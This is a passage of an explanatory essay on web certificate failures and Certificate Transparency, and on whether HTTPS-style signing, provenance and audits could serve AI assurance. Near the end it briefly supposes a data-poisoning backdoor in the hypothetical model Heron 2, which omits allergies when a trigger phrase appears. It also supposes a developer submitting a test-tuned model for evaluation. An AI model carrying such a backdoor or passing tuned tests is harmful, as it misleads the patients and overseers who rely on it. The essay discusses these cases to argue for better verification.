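At the Dutch government's request, browser makers at first kept trusting the certificates DigiNotar had issued for government sites. They stopped trusting those too when the investigation couldn't rule out that the intruder had reached the systems that issued them. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. It had passed its outside audits, yet Fox-IT found servers without antivirus software and a password weak enough to crack by brute force. Unmitigated Risk calls DigiNotar "the canonical example" of a CA failure.

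The discovery depended on luck, because no browser would have rejected the certificate if the intruder had targeted only a bank's customers.

### Making certificates public

Later in 2011, two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed what became Certificate Transparency. If certificate authorities had to publish every certificate, domain owners could look for certificates they had not requested.

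Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to several public logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The CA puts these timestamps in the finished certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari now reject public website certificates that lack them.

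The log has to be append-only, so that its operator can't quietly remove or alter an entry. Operators do this with a Merkle tree. If a log holds eight certificates, the operator computes a hash of each one, which is a 32-byte fingerprint. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes and then a single root hash, which it signs. Changing any certificate would change the root hash.

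An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the log. To prove that certificate 3 is there, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of certificate 4, the hash covering certificates 1 and 2, and the hash covering certificates 5 to 8. The person checking computes the hash of certificate 3, combines it with the other three in turn, and compares the result with the signed root hash. If they match, certificate 3 is in the log.

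An inclusion proof needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of about a billion (2³⁰) entries, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry would take about 32 gigabytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose somebody saved the root hash when the log held four certificates, and it now holds eight. The operator supplies the hash that covers certificates 5 to 8. Combining it with the saved root hash gives the new root hash only if the first four certificates haven't changed. For most other sizes the proof takes a few more hashes, but even with a billion entries it is about a kilobyte.

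Neither proof shows whether a certificate should exist. Domain owners check that with the help of monitors, programs that read every new entry and look for particular names. A monitor can alert a bank that somebody has issued a certificate for bank.example. The bank then has to find out whether one of its own staff requested it.

Certificate Transparency therefore detects wrongly issued certificates but doesn't prevent them. An attacker can use one as soon as log operators have signed promises to add it, which may be a day before it appears in the logs. Browsers usually check only the signatures on these promises, so a dishonest operator could sign one and never add the certificate, or show different versions of the log to different people. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring promises from at least two operators.

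The system also fails if nobody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian CA, issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025. According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker who could use one of them and reroute an affected user's traffic could have read and altered the web pages that user visited. Chrome and Firefox had never trusted Fina, but Microsoft had.

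### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec was one of the world's largest CAs, with over 30 percent of valid certificates in early 2015. That September, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it hadn't requested. Symantec's staff had issued it as a test. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible and reported 23 such certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found 164 certificates for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

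In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, used the logs to find another batch of improper test certificates. These led investigators to outside companies that Symantec had allowed to issue certificates in its name with too little supervision. In March Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 had been improperly issued and accused Google of exaggerating.

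The two numbers differed because Symantec was counting certificates known to be wrong, while Google was counting certificates that nobody could vouch for, since Google no longer trusted the checks behind them. Google's position prevailed because it controlled which certificates Chrome accepted.

Dropping Symantec overnight would have blocked a large part of the encrypted web, including sites whose owners had done nothing wrong. After months of public argument, Google settled on a schedule:

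| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Chrome starts to show a message about affected certificates in its tools for developers, where ordinary visitors won't see it |
| December 2017 | DigiCert takes over checking and issuing certificates for Symantec's customers |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects all remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems |

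Browsers stopped trusting the certificates issued before June 2016 first because Symantec hadn't had to log all of them, so outsiders couldn't check what it had issued. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, which offered customers free replacement certificates.

Many site owners were late to replace their certificates, even with more than a year's notice. Mozilla had planned its last step for October 2018 but put it off until December because more than 1 percent of the million most popular sites still had a certificate that Firefox was about to reject.

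### Distrust without breaking the web

Browser makers have since found a gentler method. When Google decided in 2024 to drop Entrust, another long-established CA, Chrome continued to accept the certificates Entrust had already issued and rejected only those whose earliest log timestamp fell after a date in November. Existing sites kept working, and their owners had to switch to another CA only at the next renewal. The method depends on Certificate Transparency, because a CA could otherwise backdate new certificates, as the Chinese CA WoSign had done to get round a previous deadline.

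The size of a CA still affects how quickly browser makers can act against it. In 2013 the certificates of 26 percent of HTTPS websites depended on a single CA key. In September 2025, according to figures in Unmitigated Risk, ISRG's Let's Encrypt had issued 46.5 percent of all unexpired certificates, DigiCert 22 percent and Sectigo 12 percent. Free certificates have made Let's Encrypt so large that suddenly cutting it off would cause far more disruption than dropping Symantec did, though ACME would make it fairly easy for most Let's Encrypt customers to switch to another CA.

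### eMudhra, October 2026

eMudhra, an Indian CA, was small enough for browser makers to act at once. It sold website certificates under the brand emSign. On 30 April 2025 it generated keys for 24 intermediate certificates, which link a CA's root certificate to the certificates of individual sites. Anyone could work out eight of the private keys from the public certificates.

The keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a private key is a number, d, and the public key is the point reached by adding together d copies of a fixed point on a curve. Computing the public key from d is easy, but working backwards is impractical as long as d is a random number of more than 100 digits. eMudhra's eight numbers were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. An attacker trying 1, 2, 3 and so on would find any of them within 255 steps. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked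 in milliseconds*, reports recovering all eight on a laptop in under a second. He points out that the certificates would pass every check of their structure.

An attacker with one of the six keys meant for website certificates could have impersonated any site. The other two keys were for code signing, which identifies who published a piece of software.

A researcher known as Wayne found the problem on 17 October 2026 while checking a public database of CA certificates, according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026). He proved it by signing a short message with each key. According to the timeline in *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (Generator Labs, 2026), Google received the report at 18:05 UTC and had blocked the six website keys in Chrome by 19:45. Mozilla heard at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox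 at 22:59. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

Sectigo had cross-signed all eight intermediates, so a second set of certificates existed for the same keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which covered both sets. Users didn't have to update or restart their browsers.

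On 20 October Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root behind the weak intermediates from its list, and Google said Chrome would do the same. eMudhra estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. None of the weak intermediates had ever issued a customer's certificate, according to a company statement reported in Mithun MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. Customers lost sound certificates because browser makers no longer trusted the company. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, links to complaints that two Indian government sites had stopped loading.

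eMudhra was leaving the global market for website certificates by 25 October, according to Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026). It then hired KPMG to review the incident, as Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reports.

### What the audits and reviews had missed

An auditor had given eMudhra a clean report on the creation of its root keys in 2024. The report, which emSign publishes, says the company followed its script, worked in a physically secure room, divided control among several trusted people and generated the keys inside approved hardware. It doesn't cover the intermediates from April 2025, but a CA could meet all those conditions and still produce a private key of 4. eMudhra says a flaw in its script created a second, weak set of keys inside the secure hardware during a test.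 The weak keys had names similar to the proper ones, and staff used them by mistake.

eMudhra had also had a warning. In May 2025 it published lists of revoked certificates for the six website intermediates, and the signatures on the lists didn't match the certificates. Sectigo emailed eMudhra about this on 3 June, but a filter quarantined the message. After a second email, eMudhra concluded that it had signed the lists with the wrong keys. It signed them again with the keys that matched the certificates, which were the weak keys.

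Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025) records that the company blamed a manual process, promised to automate it and added a check that each signature was valid. A private key of 4 makes valid signatures, so the new check couldn't have caught the weak keys. The case closed in July 2025 after a final call for comments. If anyone following it had asked why a second set of keys existed, the weak keys would probably have been discovered 15 months earlier.

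Google had also found lapses at eMudhra before. Mozilla Bugzilla's *Key Blocking Mechanism Fails to Validate Historical Public Key Reuse* describes a system that was supposed to reject keys known to be compromised but missed older cases. In November 2025, Google found that eMudhra had been late to disclose some CA certificates it created in 2024.

Browser makers responded much faster than in 2011, but the flaw went undetected for much longer. DigiNotar's google.com certificate circulated for seven weeks, whereas eMudhra's keys were exposed for more than 17 months, and nobody can prove they weren't used. Google found no website certificates from the six intermediates in the logs, so an attacker couldn't have fooled Chrome with its default settings, but much other software doesn't check the logs.

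That software stayed exposed after browsers were safe. Programs such as curl and Python, which servers use to download updates, generally rely on a stored list of roots and don't check whether a CA has revoked an intermediate. Generator Labs found that a standard Enterprise Linux server still accepted a site using one of the compromised intermediates, which Chrome and Firefox had been refusing since 17 October. Mozilla removed the root mainly for the benefit of such programs, many of which copy its list. Jackson says in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, the announcement on Mozilla's mailing list, that Firefox users didn't need the removal.

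### The P-256 deadline

Google plans to stop trusting P-256 CA keys from 15 March 2027, which would apply the tools used to distrust CAs to ones that have done nothing wrong. The keys are a standard type, and about a quarter of unexpired certificates depend on them, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Hurst is a former GlobalSign executive who writes Unmitigated Risk.

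Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the 15 March deadline anyway. A 90-day certificate issued on 3 December, the day of the announcement, lasts until 3 March, but one issued after 15 December would still be valid at the deadline. CAs that use P-256 therefore have less than two weeks to start issuing 90-day certificates under different keys if they want to avoid replacing them early. If certificates still lasted two or three years, Google would have had to allow much more time or break many more sites.

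Chrome will check the CA keys in the chain but not the site's own key. It won't apply the rule to private CAs that an organisation has added to Chrome for internal use. According to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026), Google's CA now discourages customers from using one of its roots. Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve CA keys are already longer than P-256.

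Other systems can't move as quickly. US phone companies use certificates to sign caller ID information, and Hurst (2026) found in *Where else does P-256 live?* that 16 of the 19 roots in that system use P-256. Those roots don't expire until at least 2035. Before the phone companies can stop relying on P-256, they will all need equipment that can handle a second kind of signature. The phone system has a regulator and an official list of trusted CAs, but nobody in it can change the software at the receiving end the way Google can change Chrome.

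### Did the failures raise adoption?

Certificates are more reliable than they were in 2011. CAs have to publish them, outsiders find mistakes, and browser makers can block a bad key within hours. The remaining errors have also changed. At a CA/Browser Forum (2026) meeting in March, a review of recent incidents found fewer manual slips and more faults in how CAs design and automate their systems. eMudhra's faulty script is an example of the second kind.

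It is much harder to show that any of this persuaded sites to adopt HTTPS. DigiNotar collapsed in 2011, but HTTPS didn't pass half of Chrome's page loads until late 2016. The Symantec case coincided with rapid growth, but it created extra work for sites that already had HTTPS and gave sites on HTTP no new reason to switch. By the time of the eMudhra incident, adoption had been almost flat for six years.

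Site owners also had little to gain individually from better policing. The volunteer who runs the hiking club's website has probably never heard of DigiNotar, and if she had, hearing about it might have made HTTPS seem less worthwhile. And she couldn't protect the club by choosing a careful CA, because an attacker could get a forged certificate from a careless one.

*Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017), a study of the safeguards that followed these failures, supports this. Its scan of 193 million domains found that only two safeguards were used widely enough to improve the security of HTTPS overall: Certificate Transparency, on 7 million domains, and a defence against attackers who force a connection onto an older protocol, on 49 million. Few sites used a more complicated feature that let owners specify which keys browsers should accept, and those that did often set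 it up wrongly. Owners who wouldn't adopt a safeguard against bad CAs are unlikely to have adopted HTTPS because CAs were improving. The founders of Let's Encrypt had also judged that difficulty held back adoption more than poor security did.

It is easier to argue that policing may have allowed browser makers to enforce HTTPS, even if it didn't cause sites to adopt it. Chrome began to require log promises for all new certificates at the end of April 2018, less than three months before it labelled every HTTP page. If forged certificates had been issued every few months with no way to detect them, Google would have had trouble defending the label. But the Chrome team had proposed labelling HTTP in 2014 on the grounds that HTTP offers no security at all, which was true however badly CAs behaved. Policing probably did more to keep HTTPS trustworthy than to make it the default.

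### The power of browser makers

Browser makers had power over CAs even without the failures. Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance* explains that CAs are trusted only because browser makers chose to delegate the job of confirming who controls a domain. The failures made browser makers more willing to use that power and made it harder for CAs to object. In 2019 CAs voted down a proposal to limit the lifetime of new certificates to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit in Safari the following year anyway, and the rest of the industry had to follow.

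Critics object that a few companies now make rules for the whole web and answer to almost nobody outside. Google's position is especially awkward because it makes the most widely used browser, operates transparency logs and runs a CA that had issued about 9 percent of unexpired certificates in September 2025. When Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, Google had to decide how to treat its own intermediates that depended on a Symantec root. Chrome exempted some of them, along with some of Apple's, with good reason, since the two companies ran them separately from Symantec.

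The P-256 plan raises a similar concern. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) notes that Google didn't say why it had singled out P-256. Google cited only the US National Security Agency's call for urgency, and the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was "no immediate threat". Google may have good reasons for keeping the details secret, but the owners of about a quarter of the web's certificates have to rely on a decision they can't examine.

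Browser makers face some limits, though none gives a CA or site owner a way to appeal. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run separate root programmes and don't always agree, as Mozilla's delay over Symantec showed. A browser that blocks too many working sites will lose users. Mozilla also discusses CAs' failures on a public mailing list and keeps public incident records, so outsiders can see how the 2025 warning about eMudhra went unheeded.

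The European Union has tried to provide some outside control. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from CAs that European governments supervise. Hundreds of security researchers had opposed the plan, warning that a government could use such a CA to intercept its citizens' traffic and that browser makers would be unable to remove it. The final version lets a browser maker act against these certificates if it has a substantiated security concern, but it must explain both the concern and the action in writing to regulators and the CA. A similar rule covering all CAs would still have let Google block eMudhra's keys within 100 minutes, but would also have required Google to explain its decision on P-256.

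## The arguments for and against applying the HTTPS lesson to AI

Several writers have proposed an equivalent of HTTPS for AI. Some want to copy the certificate itself, while others want to copy the free tools and browser warnings that made certificates common two decades later.

### What different writers want to copy

*FactSheets* (2018), a paper by IBM researchers, proposed that companies selling AI services publish a standard document about each one, covering its intended use, test results and known risks. The researchers compared these documents to the digital certificates that had made online banking possible. They expected companies to publish them voluntarily at first, until customers and peer pressure made them a requirement in practice. The history of HTTPS only partly supports this plan, because for many years voluntary adoption didn't spread far beyond shops, banks and login pages.

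Later writers draw on the push for HTTPS that began around 2015. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI agents use to connect to outside tools such as a calendar or a database. It credits Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and the US federal order with spurring the adoption of HTTPS. It suggests free, automatic scanning and certification of the servers that offer tools, and a built-in alert when an agent connects to an unverified server. Such a certificate would claim more than a web certificate does, because the scan would have to establish whether the server was secure, not just who controlled it.

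*Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?*, by Will Scott, is about hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a fingerprint of the program it is running so that a remote user can check that it's the right one. Scott thinks attestation could spread as TLS did because a few companies again control what users see. App stores, for example, could allow only attested apps to run on phones in a high-security mode. Scott doesn't mention AI, but a hospital could in principle use attestation to check that a cloud company was running Heron 2 and not a cheaper model.

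Scott says attestation still lacks good tools, a signal that users can see, and agreement on who publishes the correct fingerprint. Agreement is hard because several parties could publish one. Suppose an organisation runs Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, on Amazon's servers. Nextcloud's developer, the organisation, or a company that had repackaged the program with extra plugins could each publish a fingerprint, and the fingerprints might all differ. Scott also calls today's hardware only "mildly good" at showing that the right code is running.

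Ryan Hurst gives more weight to public alarm. In Unmitigated Risk's *Navigating Content Authentication In the Age of Generative AI*, he attributes the rapid spread of web encryption to ACME and to news of data breaches and government surveillance. He sees the same pattern in software signing, which had been possible since at least 1995 but became more common after the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and as tools became easier to use. A 1999 EU law favoured cryptographic signatures on documents, but few people used them, partly because the tools were awkward. Hurst expects signed photos, videos and documents to spread over the next decade if the tools are good enough, because generative AI has made people worry about what is real. His account leaves out browser warnings, which probably mattered too.

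Christian Paquin works on the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard behind Content Credentials. In April 2024 he predicted that media without certified provenance would one day "look very suspicious", as a site without HTTPS does now. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, makes a similar comparison in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025). He says that anyone would be suspicious if their bank's website loaded over HTTP, and that attaching credentials to media has to become the default.

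Bank customers were less wary of unencrypted pages in the mid-2000s, when some of the largest US banks still had login forms on them. People likewise have little reason to distrust an unsigned photo while most photos are unsigned.

One of the boldest proposals, from the blogger meawoppl (2026), is for AI companies to sign their models' outputs. A customer could then pass a signed legal analysis to another service, which wouldn't have to run a model itself. The AI company would play the role of a CA in TLS, except that it would be vouching for its own product rather than for somebody else. The signature would also show only which model wrote the analysis, not whether the analysis was any good.

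*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a user's post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, would stop an AI system's decision, such as a refusal of credit, from taking effect until a separate system had checked it against set conditions and released a cryptographic key. The post is wrong that HTTPS replaced trust with proof, because every chain of certificates ends at a root that a browser maker has chosen to trust. A commenter asks who would hold the equivalent position for AI, and whether it should be a public or a private body.

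### The argument in four premises

These proposals have enough in common to combine into one argument. A kind of AI attestation could become normal practice, and deserve to, if four things are true of it:

1. People or their software can check the claim cheaply, and check it again whenever they need to.
2. Some gatekeeper can refuse, demote or warn about whatever lacks the attestation, and gains by doing so.
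3. Somebody will bear the cost of producing the attestation, or demand it strongly enough that others will.
4. Outsiders can catch and remove an attester that fails, and users don't take the mark to mean more than it does.

Efforts to secure the web have fallen short when one of these was missing. CAs can't validate private addresses, so Google exempted those addresses from Chrome's permission prompt. DANE failed without support from a major browser, and StartCom's free certificates did little because site owners still had to do most of the work.

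Premise 4 is different because HTTPS spread without fully meeting it. Some visitors misread the "Secure" label, and forged certificates were hard to find before Certificate Transparency. An AI attestation could likewise become universal while its attesters were careless and its users misunderstood it, which would lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't.

The premises also affect one another. A cheap remedy makes a gatekeeper's pressure easier to justify, as free certificates did for Chrome's warnings. A powerful gatekeeper can also create demand, since a developer that has no interest in attestations may still need them to get past the download software its customers use.

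### Checking the party that supplies the evidence

HTTPS protects two parties who both want a private, genuine connection, such as the library and its visitor, from somebody else on the network. AI assurance often has to check the same company that supplies the evidence. Alder Labs would like Marlow Testing to report as few missing drugs as possible, so it might submit a version of Heron 2 tuned to the test and sell the hospital a different one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, accepts that developers should test their own models but says they "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that self-reported test results provide very little confidence on their own.

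CAs deal with dishonest applicants too, such as a fraudster who asks for a certificate for library.example. But unless they attack the network, applicants can pass domain validation only by controlling the domain, which is all the certificate confirms. A model, by contrast, can pass a safety test without being safe.

In the certificate system, the closest match to AI auditing is the audit of a CA, not the CA's check of a website. Hurst complains in Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* that CAs pay their own auditors, who are usually accountants checking that a CA follows its documented procedures, not security specialists looking for weaknesses. He calls a clean report "the floor, not the ceiling". eMudhra received a clean report but still generated guessable keys the following year. If an audit offers so little protection even in an industry with detailed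 common rules, an auditor at Thorne & Pell could miss a flaw in how Alder Labs maintains a medical model.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same concern about US proposals to license private verifiers, whom developers would typically choose and pay. Site owners also choose and pay their CAs, but that arrangement works better because public logs expose CAs' mistakes and browser makers can act on them.

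In another post on Unmitigated Risk, Hurst argues that AI assurance needs evidence from the running system, such as a signed record of which code ran and which policy it applied. Assurance would then depend less on the audited company's word. Such a record could show that Alder Labs had swapped one model for another, but not whether the right model summarised patients' notes well.

### Safety depends on use

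A domain certificate means the same thing whether the site sells shoes or lists hiking routes, but a safety attestation for an AI model depends on how the model is used. An attestation for Heron 2 might be sound while the hospital uses the model for summaries but worthless if doctors start asking it for doses, even though the model hasn't changed. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) add in *Building Trust* that society's expectations change, so people may come to see a model's behaviour as harmful years after its release.

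Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat partly accept the HTTPS comparison. They think easy tools helped both HTTPS and software signing to spread, and that better tools might do the same for AI safety. But they point out that security measures of this kind succeed when developers can add them without much effect on the main product. The library could get a certificate without removing books from its catalogue, but making a model safer may mean holding back some of what it can do, and companies racing to improve their models may refuse. Under the rule for when a site switches, a developer considering a safety attestation would have to weigh lost capability as well as the auditor's fee, and no free tool can remove that loss.

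### A standard that was ready

HTTPS was also far more mature when the push to make it the default began than AI assurance is now. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) traces digital certificates to a 1978 proposal and their standard format, X.509, to 1988. Let's Encrypt opened 27 years after that and issued the same kind of certificate, but changed how sites got one.

Content Credentials don't have that head start. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. AI evaluation may be even less mature. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that supports independent verification, calls the field a new discipline and notes that other assurance professions took decades to develop.

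It also took time to settle who controlled the certificate system. According to Mueller, many early experts expected governments to be at the top. A 1995 Utah law made a state agency the root CA, and Washington, Florida and California passed laws based on it. Companies and technical bodies took over instead, and by 2015 browser makers clearly controlled which CAs their users trusted.

This objection is about timing more than principle. The mature standard did little for most websites until costs fell and pressure to adopt it grew, and engineers were still fixing parts of the system, such as Let's Encrypt's flawed challenge, during the push for adoption. But fixes were easier because certificates expire and sites can replace them. A commenter on flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* points out that a photo's signature may have to stay secure for decades,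 and by then someone might be able to forge a "historical" picture with valid credentials.

The post, a reply to Bores, argues that C2PA could work like HTTPS only if platforms refused to show unsigned content, which would favour large media companies and put everyone else under suspicion. But Chrome still lets visitors open HTTP pages. The worry about suspicion is more serious. A hiking club can remove Chrome's warning from its website with a free certificate, but a witness who films a police officer may have good reason not to sign the video. Paquin acknowledges the privacy problem and hopes newer cryptography will let people prove where a file came from without revealing who they are.

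The same post also argues that HTTPS spread because the payment card industry threatened to cut off businesses that didn't protect card details, and that nobody has similar power over people who make videos. Card rules can explain why shops encrypted their payment pages, but not why blogs, news sites and hiking clubs that never took card payments later adopted HTTPS.

### Why the kind of attestation matters

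A defender of the comparison can accept most of these objections and reply that they don't apply equally to every attestation. The statements about Heron 2 show the difference:

| Objection | Provenance: "This file is Heron 2" | Evaluation: "It left out a drug from nine summaries" | Safety: "It meets the national standard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under scrutiny supplies the evidence | A minor problem if the engineer's worry is tampering after release | A problem if Alder Labs can submit a different model for testing | A serious problem, since the auditor needs Alder Labs' records and staff |
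| The claim depends on use | No | Partly, because the result may not carry over to other notes or instructions | Yes |
| The method is too new | Not for signing a file, though Content Credentials are still developing | Yes, for many tests | Yes |

The comparison could therefore hold for provenance and fail for safety, with evaluation somewhere in between. The blog Data Leverage divides the subject differently, with separate attestations for the people who contributed training data, the experts who evaluated a model, the model that produced an output and the products built with it. Its author thinks evaluation is the most likely place to start because it has much more funding and momentum than efforts to document training data. The HTTPS comparison suggests starting with provenance instead, because provenance is easier to check.

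A sceptic can answer that the easiest attestation to spread is also the least informative. The hospital's insurer wants to know whether Heron 2 will harm patients, and a signed file doesn't help answer that. The same could be said of domain validation, but it was still worth having because encryption protects visitors whoever runs the site. A signed model file also guards against tampering and lets other attesters identify exactly which model they mean. Marlow Testing's result is of little use to the purchasing manager unless she can confirm that Marlow tested the model she is buying.

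## Whether a machine can check what an AI attestation claims

The hospital's systems engineer could check Alder Labs' signature on Heron 2 with a single command. Software could check the signatures on Marlow Testing's result and Thorne & Pell's audit just as easily, but checking whether the claims in those two statements are true takes much more work.

### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Alder Labs could use the format with Sigstore, a free service for signing software:

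1. **Hash.** Alder Labs' signing program computes a fingerprint of each file in the release. The files include the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.
2. **List.** The program puts the fingerprints in a list called a manifest.
3. **Sign.** An employee logs in with a work account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a key, and the program uses the key to sign the manifest.
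4. **Log.** Sigstore records the event in a public log, much as CAs record certificates in Certificate Transparency logs.
5. **Verify.** After downloading the model, the engineer's software recomputes the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest and checks whose account signed it.

Alder Labs has no long-term key to protect, which *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes as Sigstore's main change from older systems. But the engineer has to find out from a source she trusts which account to expect, whereas a browser gets the right domain name from the address bar. If she accepted any valid signature, she would accept a doctored copy of Heron 2 that an impostor had signed with his own account. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives users of its Granite models an email address to check for.

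The check adds very little time if the download software does it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) covers models of up to 140 gigabytes. Computing the fingerprints during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards to compute them added up to 53 percent.

A signature on the files doesn't show how Alder Labs made them. For ordinary software, a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) documents this with signed build records, which list the source code, the system that built the program, the build settings and the other software used. The 2021 version has four levels, from a basic record to an isolated build process with review by two people. With a good enough record, an outsider can sometimes rebuild the program and compare it with the original byte for byte.

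Outsiders can rarely check a claim about how a large model was trained, because they would need the training data and would have to repeat the training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where a model's data came from. It proposes signed statements that tie the datasets, training code, settings and chips to the finished model's fingerprint. Before an organisation used a model, software would check these statements and then allow, quarantine or block the model. This is a position paper and reports no test results. Even if the proposal worked, Alder Labs' signed statement that it trained Heron 2 on certain records would not prove that it had.

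### How many models carry signatures

The most recent direct count of signatures seems to date from 2023, before the OpenSSF format existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million updates to models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of the updates, or less than 0.1 percent, and 296 of those signatures passed Hugging Face's check. Hugging Face didn't publish the signers' public keys, so the researchers couldn't tell why the other signatures failed.

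The same study found signatures on 97.1 percent of files at Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires publishers to sign their files. At each of the three registries that don't require signatures, no more than 1 percent of files were signed. But about a quarter of Maven Central's signatures were invalid, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired key. A requirement can make publishers sign without making them manage their keys well. Sigstore's short-lived keys spare publishers much of the work of key management.

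Some large publishers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its own catalogue, and IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* says the company signs every Granite 4.0 model it puts on Hugging Face. The overall share of models that are signed could have grown a lot since 2023, but two companies can't have changed it much by themselves. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) draws on records of 2.94 million public models.

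Most publishers don't even make unsigned statements about where their models came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that publishers named the training datasets in the standard field for 7.1 percent of 1.92 million Hugging Face models, and named the base model for 29.6 percent.

Checking may be even rarer than signing. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for uses of 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. It found references in more than 5,000 software projects, and its analysis of common patterns in the Python code found no sign that any of it verified where a model came from. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than most, so the finding may not apply to everyone. Still, Kliukovkin says that organisations have to enforce signatures manually when they load a model.

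### What a valid signature leaves out

A hospital that runs Heron 2 on its own computers may well use a copy compressed by quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely. Someone other than the developer usually makes these copies. The compressed file has a different fingerprint, so Alder Labs' signature doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but their signature wouldn't show that it was a faithful copy of Heron 2.

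The engineer could check by compressing the original model herself and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this is possible for 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. For 148 of them, the inputs were available in principle, but none recorded enough about the computer and software that did the compression for this check.

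The missing details matter because two computers can round the same calculation differently. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections. Using only the publisher's description, they matched one. They matched seven once they also specified how the software combined multiplication with addition and how precisely it stored each part of the model. One software setting made the two types of computer they tested agree on nearly every file, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make most such copies checkable with little downside. An approximate match wouldn't be enough, because the statistical test they tried missed a small, carefully placed change to the weights.

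Checking that a model exactly matches the original doesn't protect the hospital if the original is bad. Suppose an attacker plants records in Heron 2's training data that teach it to leave out allergies whenever a note contains a particular phrase. Alder Labs doesn't notice and signs the model. Every fingerprint matches, and the hospital receives a validly signed model with the hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that neither integrity checks nor file scans can rule this out.

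The hospital might also fine-tune Heron 2, which means training it further on the hospital's own notes. This changes the weights, so the original signature no longer applies. Researchers have tried to track modified models with watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's weights or outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that common changes, including fine-tuning and quantisation, can make current watermarks undetectable.

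If the hospital uses Heron 2 through an application programming interface (API), the engineer has no file to check. The hospital sends each note to Alder Labs' computers and receives a summary, and Alder Labs could switch to a cheaper model under the same name. Signing the summaries would prove only that Alder Labs sent them. To detect a switch, somebody would have to compare the model's behaviour over time or get evidence from the computer that runs it.

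### What a signed test result must specify

Marlow's statement about Heron 2 has to record the conditions of the test precisely enough for somebody else to repeat it.

| Detail | What Marlow should record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The fingerprint of Heron 2 and its settings, including how much randomness it uses | Alder Labs sells a different version |
| Test | The fingerprint of the 500 records | Somebody substitutes easier records |
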